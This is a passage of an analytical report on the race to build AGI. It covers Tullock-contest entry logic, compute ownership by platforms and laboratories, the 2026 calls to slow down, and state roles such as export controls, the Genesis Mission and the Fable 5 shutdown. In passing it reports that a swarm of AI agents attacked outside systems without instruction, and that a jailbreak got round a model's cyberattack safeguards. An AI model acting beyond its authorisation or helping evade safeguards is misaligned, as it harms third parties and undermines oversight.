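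Most of the 43 games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Three facilitators separately wrote down the patterns they remembered and then grouped them together.

An earlier version of the study, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), lists twelve recurring patterns. Companies usually raced each other and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Teams tended to split into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation usually required governments to step in, and players often deceived each other even after reaching an agreement. Every team tried to accumulate researchers, chips and data.

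Two of the patterns affect whether an actor has reason to enter. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, so some teams gained capabilities without paying to develop them. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. If that happened in reality, coming second would be worth something, and the contest would attract more entrants than the basic formula suggests.

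But the games are poor evidence about who would enter, because every team was already in the race when play began. Some of the results also came from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually lagged behind. The three facilitators also helped create the game and co-wrote the study, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. The patterns are best treated as possibilities that informed people find plausible, and how often they appeared in the games is weak evidence of how likely they are.

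### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, staff of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures at one count, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate pause, and said that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

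On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. Recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry, he wrote, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being told to. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction of his proposal. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they built.

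Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there was no new law by early December (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

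Meanwhile, the companies kept developing AI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

One explanation is a collective-action problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company would prefer everyone to slow down, but a company that slows alone may lose customers and influence while the danger remains, so it makes sense to ask for a binding rule and keep building until there is one. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that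 he worried competitors would not coordinate.

The other explanation is self-interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and said that big labs could absorb the fixed costs it would impose. In terms of the entry formula, the charge is that the plan would raise *F* to keep others out. OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed in June to sell shares to the public, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful can be good advertising. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay, though the rise could have had other causes.

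The argument about fixed costs is weak for companies at the frontier. Even if compliance cost $100 million, it would add only 1 percent to a fixed cost of $10 billion and lower the number of viable entrants by about half a percent. The same cost would matter much more to a small developer, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. That rule would burden the leader most, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to protect the leader.

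Anthropic's voluntary measures are harder to interpret. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice, since it would use up half of a three-month lead and Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that hopelessly inadequate. A company would do less alone than it would accept under a common rule whether it was caught in a prisoner's dilemma or only pretending to want the rule. Safety and commercial motives can also coexist. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing their commercial advantage, so it could make AI safer while protecting the leaders' position.

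On either explanation, the leaders will keep building as long as their rivals do. A company's call to slow down is therefore not a sign that it is about to leave the race. Its spending and training runs are better evidence of its intentions.

Pacing could attract new entrants. If competitors in the Tullock contest agreed to halve their spending on getting ahead, each would keep more of its expected winnings, and a $1 trillion prize with a fixed cost of $100 billion would support 5 entrants instead of 3. An agreement would therefore have to cover newcomers too. Under a law that applies only to frontier companies, a follower could keep working at full speed until it had nearly caught up.

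## Assessing large technology platforms

Technology platforms have already paid for much of what a newcomer would have to buy. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, capital spending was about $110 billion at Microsoft, $90 billion at Google and $72 billion at Meta. None of the three says how much of this went on AI. The money comes largely from older businesses, such as Meta's advertising sales of more than $200 billion a year, so a platform can fund a loss-making AI laboratory for a long time. But even platforms have limited room to spend more, because capital spending now consumes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

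### What the platforms own

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' top rated speeds. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

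The companies don't publish such inventories, so Epoch AI estimated how many chips each manufacturer had sold and divided them among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half splits, and Epoch checked their figures against each company's capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. The same share in 2025 would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips in the middle of an AI boom, so Epoch raised it to about 13 percent. The method is good enough to rank Google first, but the totals could easily be off by several percentage points. Epoch had earlier put the five companies' share at about two-thirds.

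Google's lead comes from its TPUs, chips it designs itself, which supply almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a recent TPU costs 44 percent less per hour than a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin, so its computing may cost less than half of what a lab pays to rent Nvidia chips. Amazon has its own Trainium chips. Microsoft's Maia 200 is newer, and Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that running the company's own models on it gives 1.4 times the performance per watt.

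Platforms also have customers and data that can't be bought quickly. Microsoft can put a new model directly into Excel or Outlook. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that the most valuable training data are the records an AI agent leaves as it works inside an organisation. In Microsoft's own test, a model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while running up to ten times more efficiently.

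### How much of it goes to frontier AI

Much of this hardware is used for purposes other than building frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips for recommendation systems, which choose the adverts and posts people see.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately what five leading laboratories use for research, training and serving their models:

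| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind starts from the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. Because chips take months to install, Epoch AI assumes that about 69 percent, or 3.4 million, were running. It assigns DeepMind roughly a third of the half used for cloud services, because enterprise customers use Google's Gemini models there, and 57 percent of the half used internally, for a total of 46 percent of the running chips. Google owned nearly three times as much computing capacity as OpenAI used, but DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI.

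These shares involve a lot of guesswork. For example, the estimate that Meta's laboratory gets about half of the company's chips is based partly on a few offhand remarks on a podcast.

Ownership still matters because a platform can reassign its chips. According to Epoch's figures, about 700,000 H100-equivalents inside Google served neither DeepMind nor the cloud business, more than SpaceXAI used in total. Google could move some of them to DeepMind without breaking any customer contracts, but those chips support the advertising business, which pays for DeepMind.

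### Building, funding and hiring

Google develops its AI models in-house, although it got its laboratory by buying DeepMind in 2014. In 2023 its leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of its search business, which gave them a strong defensive motive. The accounting line that includes most of Google's shared AI research was almost $17 billion in 2025, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google fully controls the resulting models and bears the whole cost if they disappoint.

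A platform can instead fund an independent laboratory. The laboratory spends much of the money on the platform's cloud, and the platform gets shares and the right to sell the laboratory's models. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by August 2025, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025). That October, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*, it exchanged its profit-sharing rights for 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion and, on paper, a tenfold return.

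The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and let OpenAI buy more computing power elsewhere. After another renegotiation in April 2026, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 but lost exclusivity, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply most of its computing power. The arrangement also created demand for Amazon's Trainium chips. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at one site in Indiana, and Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used more than half of all Trainium2 capacity. Amazon has since also become a major investor in OpenAI. Its investments in the two laboratories could exceed $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova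 AI models*.

The third route is to hire a team and license its work without buying the company. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection, a start-up led by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI. Amazon built a research laboratory around the people it hired from Adept, but closed it in July 2026 amid layoffs, as Mint's *Amazon layoffs* reports. A 2024 deal with the robotics company Covariant worked out better for Amazon, though not as planned. Amazon licensed Covariant's models and hired about a quarter of its staff to improve warehouse robots, and one of those hires, Pieter Abbeel, now leads Amazon's frontier-model group. Hiring a team is quick, but the value of the deal depends on whether the people stay and what the platform lets them do.

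### Microsoft's and Amazon's own models

Microsoft's first large in-house model, MAI-1-preview, ranked 13th on a public leaderboard in August 2025. Microsoft's first reasoning model, released in June 2026, roughly matched V3.2, a DeepSeek model from December 2025. In October the company finished the first stage of training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, using 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days.

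Epoch counts each of these chips as about 2.5 H100s, so the run used roughly 5 × 10^25 operations. At a 2025 contract price of $3.30 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $50 million, or about four hours of Microsoft's average capital spending that year.

Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, according to the Chinese news report *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026). That would put OpenAI's run at about 2 × 10^26 operations, which is plausible. Microsoft could make the comparison because funding OpenAI gave it technical information about OpenAI's models that outsiders lack. But a base model needs further training before it is a product, and OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.6.

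Microsoft's models are close behind the leading ones. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2, released in November, has 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the price. These are Microsoft's own numbers, and the headline coding comparison leaves out Astra, OpenAI's strongest model. A gap of a few points on a benchmark can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks.

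Amazon started earlier but has achieved less. In 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed the company to compete at the cutting edge, and Amazon set up six research groups. They produced a broad family of models called Nova, but in 2026 Amazon stopped developing most of them to concentrate on one frontier model. It released that model, Ergo, with open weights in December. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's internal software-engineering test but trailed GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon says it intends to train larger models.

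### Meta as a test of whether resources are enough

Few companies could match Meta's resources when it trained Llama 4. In 2024 Meta used 16,000 H100s to train a version of Llama 3 with about twice the training compute of GPT-4. For Llama 4 it built a cluster of 100,000. The model was a disappointment when it came out in April 2025, and TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, calls it a failure.

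Meta's planned capital spending of about $70 billion that year makes the failure look worse than it was, because most such spending had historically gone to recommendation systems and other core business. The Llama 4 cluster held only about 15 percent of Meta's AI computing capacity. But this doesn't excuse the result, because the cluster was probably comparable to a serious rival's. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) notes that xAI trained a version of its Grok model on more than 100,000 of the same chips. This suggests that Meta lacked something other than chips.

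Meta seems to have concluded that it lacked the right people. In 2025 it reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered top researchers enormous pay packages, personally delivered soup to some of them, and promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. So far, Meta's money has kept it in the race after a failure that might have put a start-up out of business, but Meta has not taken the lead.

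### Chinese platforms

China's large platforms have similar assets, apart from chips. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud business, and publishes the Qwen family of open-weight models. ByteDance owns TikTok, Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and Baidu runs a search engine. Huawei makes telecoms equipment and designs the Ascend AI chips.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about a million H100-equivalents, or roughly what Meta's laboratory alone used. Epoch doesn't break the total down by company, and it leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. One estimate put smuggling at more than 100,000 chips in 2024, which is substantial for a single company but too few to close a gap of millions of H100-equivalents.

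If one platform held a fifth of the Chinese total, it would have 200,000 H100-equivalents. If it used half for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, and a tenth of that for final training runs, it could perform about 10^26 operations of final training a year, enough for one run about twice the size of MAI-Base-2. With the same shares, OpenAI could perform nine times as many. A Chinese platform could therefore train a strong model despite a chip shortage, but it would have less compute for experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

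Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing, at least by rated speed, after Nvidia's official exports paused. But Chinese developers seldom document training on Huawei's chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) surveyed the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found only one notable laboratory, Z.ai, that disclosed doing so. Others may train on Huawei's chips without disclosing it, as DeepSeek reportedly does.

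Chinese platforms can make up for some of the compute they lack by using open weights and distillation, and US agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling American models. But the best-known Chinese rivals to American models come from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are much smaller companies, so size hasn't guaranteed the platforms the best model, just as it hasn't for Meta.

### Racing or selling to the racers

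A platform that gives chips to its own laboratory loses the rent it could have charged for them. At about $1.34 an hour, a typical long-term price in 2025, one H100-equivalent brings in $11,700 a year. At that price, the capacity used by Meta's laboratory would rent for about $12 billion a year, and DeepMind's for about $19 billion. Rental prices had risen by around 30 percent by May 2026, so this cost of racing has risen too.

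A platform that sells computing capacity also gets paid whoever wins the race. In a Tullock contest with ten equal entrants and a $1 trillion prize, the entrants together spend $900 billion trying to win, and much of that money would go to the owners of data centres. Oracle is the clearest example of a platform that depends on this demand. Even SpaceXAI rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, though it has ambitions to develop frontier AI itself.

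But a seller can depend on very few buyers. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog of future sales after the October 2025 agreement. This dependence may grow if the leading laboratories keep expanding faster than everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the total each year, and hold about 80 percent within five years. They could then make the cloud companies compete for their business, or build more of their own data centres.

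Platforms also depend on the models inside their products. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* argues that Microsoft could lose control of a core part of its business if an outside model controls more and more of the work done in its software. In an interview in *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, calls self-sufficiency a long-term mission.

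An in-house model can be worth having even if it never leads. A platform that pays $10 billion a year for outside models and moves half of this work to its own model at 40 percent of the cost would save $3 billion a year, easily enough to fund a follower's research. It could also bargain harder over the other half, because it would have a replacement for its suppliers' models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that every model is replaceable.

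For a platform with a large cloud business, the safest choice looks like selling to all the racers while building a cheaper model a few months behind them. Amazon came close to this in December 2026, when it launched Ergo at an event where OpenAI's Sam Altman joined the head of Amazon's cloud business on stage. The choice looks worse if an early lead in AGI is decisive, because a winner might no longer need its suppliers or honor their shares. Google hedges against both outcomes by selling computing power to Anthropic and racing against it. Meta is the only one of the five American platforms without a major cloud business, so it has more reason to use its chips for its own model.

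### The level at which each platform takes part

Google is the only platform whose own models clearly make it a leader, although Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with agents.

Microsoft is a follower, probably months behind, but it also holds OpenAI's frontier models under a licence that runs until 2032. It is the platform most likely to move up, given its progress since August 2025 and how little of its budget MAI-Base-2 used. Amazon is also a follower. It has a weaker record than Microsoft and less need to lead while Anthropic and OpenAI buy its computing. Meta is a follower too, though it has the resources to lead. Oracle supplies others in the race but doesn't build a frontier model of its own.

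Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu can take part as followers. More chips would let them run more experiments and might bring one of them to the frontier. Huawei can too, but it matters more as the supplier that determines how much computing power the others can get when Nvidia's chips are unavailable.

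## Assessing states

A state may change the race without training a model, because governments can tax, classify research, seize property and forbid sales. Far fewer states are trying to build AGI than talk of national AI races suggests, but some of the others still decide who gets chips and who may use the best models.

### How to tell what a state is doing

A state can take part in at least six ways, and each leaves different evidence.

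| What the state does | Where it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for research | Grants, laboratory budgets | The American Genesis Mission |
| Buys | Procurement contracts | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025 |
| Invests | Shareholdings and voting rights | The US government's 10 percent of Intel |
| Directs companies | Orders, licences, official "guidance" | Chinese pressure on companies not to buy Nvidia chips |
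| Controls access | Export rules | The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 |
| Builds its own system | Training budgets in the billions, large allocations of chips | No public case at the frontier |

A state's budget is the quickest check on whether it is racing to the frontier. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a national programme with a total budget of $1 billion is not in that race, whatever it is called. Chips are a good second check, because a frontier project needs hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents run by one organisation. If the project is secret, the state could hide its budget more easily than its power supply.

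The size of a government's stake in a company can be a poor guide to its control. The US government owns 10 percent of Intel but has little control over it, because it agreed to vote its shares with the company's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it holds only a single "golden share", which lets it veto some important decisions. A government's legal powers can also be a poor guide to its involvement, since most governments have emergency powers that they rarely use. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets an American president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. If a president used it to send Nvidia's output to a federal laboratory, that would be strong evidence of a state-run project.

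### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The Genesis Mission is an American project to use AI in science rather than to build AGI, although the executive order that launched it in November 2025 compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project (White House, 2025). *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) lists 18 challenges for more than 15 federal agencies, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, materials for nuclear weapons and 150 petabytes of space data. None of them is to build a general AI system. The closest is a project to design better microchips with frontier AI, which could speed up the race indirectly.

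The $5 billion budget fits this reading. It is about what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and the government has spread it across agencies and hundreds of projects.

Companies also supply their models to the state. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including computing credits and access to their models. In October, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* (2026), eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion in tools and computing. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. A company that pledges its own products may spend much less than their stated value.

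Those pledges made up about 40 percent of a science programme worth over $6 billion. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* itemises most of the rest, including $1.8 billion for virtual models of cells, $1 billion for university computing and training, and $215 million for a quantum-computing competition. The administration uses "superintelligence" in connection with the programme to mean AI that scientists will use, and no item pays for building it. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) objects that the pledges came while the administration was cutting federal funding for research on chronic disease and climate change. If so, part of the programme replaces public science instead of adding to it.

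### The order that shut down Fable 5

The US government has affected the race far more by controlling access. In June 2026 it took the leading AI model off the market within a week of its release, at almost no cost to itself.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June. It required Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users. Although the order did not mention Americans, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because that was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

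National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department issued the directive, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Miller's (2026) *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, so the shutdown lasted 18 days.

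The reason for it is less certain, because the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The company, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without any jailbreak.

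Politics may also have played a part. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist. President Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see the company as a national security threat. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast cited a *Wired* report that the administration was also worried about a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

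A later attempt at control was softer than the Fable directive because it was only a request. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies, which had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, accepted only part of the request. Their joint statement on 5 December announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

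### Shares in the AI companies

The administration has also considered becoming a part-owner of AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump confirmed talks about a plan to give the public a share of the companies' profits. OpenAI would have donated shares to a fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 percent of the leading companies.

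In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. At the end of September, Trump ruled out nationalising the laboratories. When asked about taking shares instead, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals by the administration for company shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion in all and some made on untested legal authority. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration made its investments without the approval of Congress, and that Trump was weighing a stake in Nvidia in December 2026.

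A small stake would make the government richer without making it a builder, and might make it less willing to restrain the companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A stake like that gives its owner a reason to want the company to grow. A government with shares in Anthropic, for example, would have lost money by shutting down Fable.

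### Should the United States run a Manhattan Project?

A state-run project would pool resources that rivals now hold separately. At the end of 2025 the five leading American laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so an increase of that size would equal about nine months of progress. The gain would be smaller in practice, because much of the capacity serves customers, whom the project would have to keep serving or abandon.

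Supporters also expect better security. A government can vet staff, guard buildings and prosecute leaks more effectively than a company, and the theft of model weights would erase much of a lead that had been expensive to build. A single project would also remove the commercial pressure to release models early. And if AGI is as powerful as a weapon, many people would rather have elected officials in charge of it than a chief executive.

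The need for funding is a weaker reason to expect states to join the race. The original Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output in its most expensive year, and the same share today would be about $125 billion. Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent more than twice that on capital investment in 2025. The wartime government had to pay because there was no market for atomic bombs, whereas private investors are eager to fund AI.

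A takeover would also disrupt the work it was meant to speed up. The Fable order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a classified project would probably exclude many of the same people. The remaining staff could resign. Nobody could say when the project was finished, because AI has no single test like the 1945 atomic bomb test in New Mexico.

The effect on safety depends on how China responds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, five teams with moderate enmity (0.5) and full knowledge of each other's capability have a 67 percent chance of disaster. Merging them into two national projects lowers this to 42 percent if enmity stays the same. But if each country comes to consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk returns to 67 percent. A project named after a bomb seems likely to raise enmity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals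 would try to sabotage such a project before it succeeded.

On balance, the case against expecting states to join the race looks stronger as long as private investment continues and the government can stop a release. A serious theft of model weights from a leading company, or a collapse in investment, would change that.

### China's plans and its companies

Since 2017, China has had a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Several facts suggest that this goal includes AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The state also supports research bodies such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The last has AGI in its name, and its director,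 Zhu Songchun, has urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave nuclear weapons and satellites, which suggests that the government hadn't done so.

China's national targets suggest a focus on applying AI widely. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and sets no date for AGI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes China's approach as driven by security, focused on regime stability and control over how people use AI. A government with those priorities might not want a system that nobody can reliably control.

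In 2025, China started a state fund for the AI industry with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), less than Microsoft invested in an average month that year. China's latest state fund for semiconductors has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much. Better chips would help an AGI project, but they would also help carmakers and phone companies, so the semiconductor fund doesn't show whether China is pursuing AGI.

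Chinese companies have more freedom than the term "state-directed" implies. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, which chose AGI as its own goal. But the state can intervene whenever it wants. It requires public chatbots to pass a review, holds small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek staff. In 2025 officials also pressed companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, which helped Huawei but hindered the companies' own research.

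These facts fit a state that wants strong companies and wide use of AI, and lets some of those companies pursue AGI. Rendall and colleagues similarly found no clear Chinese determination to race to superintelligence. China's approach could change quickly, because the state could order companies to pool their chips. But at the end of 2025, all Chinese-owned chips together had only 57 percent of the computing capacity that OpenAI used, so a national project would have started with less computing power than that one American company unless rented and smuggled chips made up the difference.

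### What chip export controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Separate rules cover the machines that make such chips, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of some of their own chipmaking machines. The chip controls set performance limits, so Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips that fell just below them. Washington tightened the limits in 2023 and stopped sales of one of these chips, the H20, in April 2025. It allowed H20 sales again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 percent.

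Export controls have mainly affected the quantity of chips Chinese companies can get. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo and never money. But the controls can't explain the whole gap in computing capacity, since Chinese platforms also spend less than American ones. Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years comes to about $18 billion a year, a sixth of Microsoft's capital spending in 2025.

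The controls have had less effect on the quality of China's best models. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models below 3 percent, although private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States. The 3 percent figure may understate the gap on hard tasks, and the investment figure leaves out Chinese state funds. Chinese developers also save compute through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

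The controls therefore seem to have made it harder for China to lead but done little to stop it from following. They have also given Huawei a protected market. Whether they were worth it depends on when AGI arrives. If it comes within a few years, a shortage of chips now could be decisive. If it takes 15 years, a stronger Chinese chip industry might cancel the benefit.

### Middle powers

The Tony Blair Institute puts more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity under the control of the United States and China. Since Chinese companies own so little, most of that must be American. The public money that other countries have set aside for AI is also small next to what the leading companies spend:

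| Programme | Public money | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI unit | £500 million | $0.65 billion |
| IndiaAI Mission, five years | 104 billion rupees | $1.2 billion |
| Japanese support for domestic AI models, five years | about 1 trillion yen | $6.5 billion |
| South Korea's AI budget for 2026 | about 10 trillion won | $7 billion |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" (planned, counting on private money too) | €20 billion | $23 billion |

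Britain has mostly chosen to invest. Ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute* reports that the country's Sovereign AI unit works like a state-backed venture fund and that Britain has not tried to build a national laboratory for foundation models. The unit owns part of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Silver wants to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human text.

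This is a cheap bet on a different method. At typical 2025 rental prices, the unit's entire £500 million would rent about 55,000 H100-equivalents for a year, 3 percent of what OpenAI used. A minority stake also doesn't give Britain the company's weights or a veto over its sale to an American platform, as happened when Google bought DeepMind. To stop such a sale, Britain would have to rely on a 2021 law that lets ministers block takeovers on security grounds.

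The Gulf states have plenty of money but need American permission to buy chips. The United Arab Emirates is spending $20 billion on a data-centre project with OpenAI, but the investor Nathan Benaich, writing in Fortune (2025), points out that this supposedly sovereign project relies entirely on American chips and software. In November 2025 the United States allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That is over twice as many chips as Microsoft used to train MAI-Base-2, so either country could train a similar model if it could hire the staff. Both seem at least as interested in renting out computing capacity and owning shares in American laboratories as in training their own models.

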